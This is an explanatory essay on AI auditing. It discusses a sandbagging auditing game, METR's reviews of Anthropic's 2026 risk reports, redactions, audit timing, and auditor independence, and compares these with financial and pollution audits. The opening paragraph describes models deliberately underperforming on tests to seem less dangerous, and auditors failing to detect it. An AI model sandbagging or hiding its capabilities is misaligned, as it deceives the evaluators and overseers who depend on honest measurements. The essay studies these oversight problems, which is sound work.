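*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a more discouraging result. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internals. Further training revealed the hidden abilities most consistently, but it caused false alarms because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

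In both games, someone had planted the fault, and the investigators knew there might be something to find. An auditor of a commercial model may be looking for a fault that doesn't exist, and has to decide when to stop looking.

### METR on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to make that kind of decision about its own models in August 2026. Its risk report covers misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. The company judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based this judgment on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

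In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

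METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the argument for it. A bank supervisor might similarly think poorly of a lender's model but agree that it can't bankrupt the bank, because the bank uses it only for small loans. That judgement is reasonable, but it no longer holds once the bank starts using the model for mortgages. Judgements about AI models can become outdated in a similar way as the models grow more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

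Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged a written argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

Reading a developer's argument closely can still expose mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, partly because of newer evidence, but considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

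A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. In the public report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Only someone with access to both versions could have told the public that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in the public one.

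More access didn't give the public much more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, so its independence matters more.

### After the next update

Audits also go out of date when a company changes its model. New York's law requires an audit once a year, so a tool that its vendor updates every month could have eleven unaudited versions between audits.

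Repeating an audit of a credit model can take little work. The auditor keeps 10,000 applications, runs them through the old and new versions, and finds the decisions that changed. If the update reversed 150 decisions, she can examine all of them and check whether they mainly affect one group. A regulator could require this comparison whenever the lender retrains the model, adds an input variable or starts using it for a new kind of loan.

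Language models are harder to compare because their answers vary from run to run, and because developers may train later versions on questions that have become public. Auditors need new questions each time as well as the old ones. They may also have little time. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to query the model and tested it on five tasks. METR looked mainly at how far the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

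Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and so before any release-day audit. METR (2026) now considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its release. It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A periodic assessment can cover monitoring, security and unreleased models together. It suits developers of general models better than it suits lenders, whose model updates can change individual lending decisions the same day.

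### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. The terms also let METR say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

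In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

The criticism is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since Anthropic can end their arrangement and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But METR probably has some independence, because it called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate in a review that Anthropic had the power to block. METR's ties to Anthropic are a reason to have a second evaluator repeat some of the work, which Anthropic could allow by giving other groups the same access. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also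 stresses repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

Casper and colleagues describe how US law holds all registered financial auditors to common standards and conflict-of-interest rules, which agencies enforce. AI auditors have no comparable obligations, and most depend on the company for access even when they take no money from it. For example, METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

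Employers in New York choose and pay the firms that audit their hiring tools. An auditor known for finding problems may lose business to one that finds fewer. Critics of credit rating agencies described a similar pressure after the 2008 financial crisis. Public funding would remove this pressure but requires a budget that few agencies have. A regulator would avoid both problems by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund financed by company fees.

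The evidence that such an arrangement works is good, although it comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) took a random half of the factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown, but a regulator could adopt all of them for audits of hiring and credit models without waiting for better interpretability tools.
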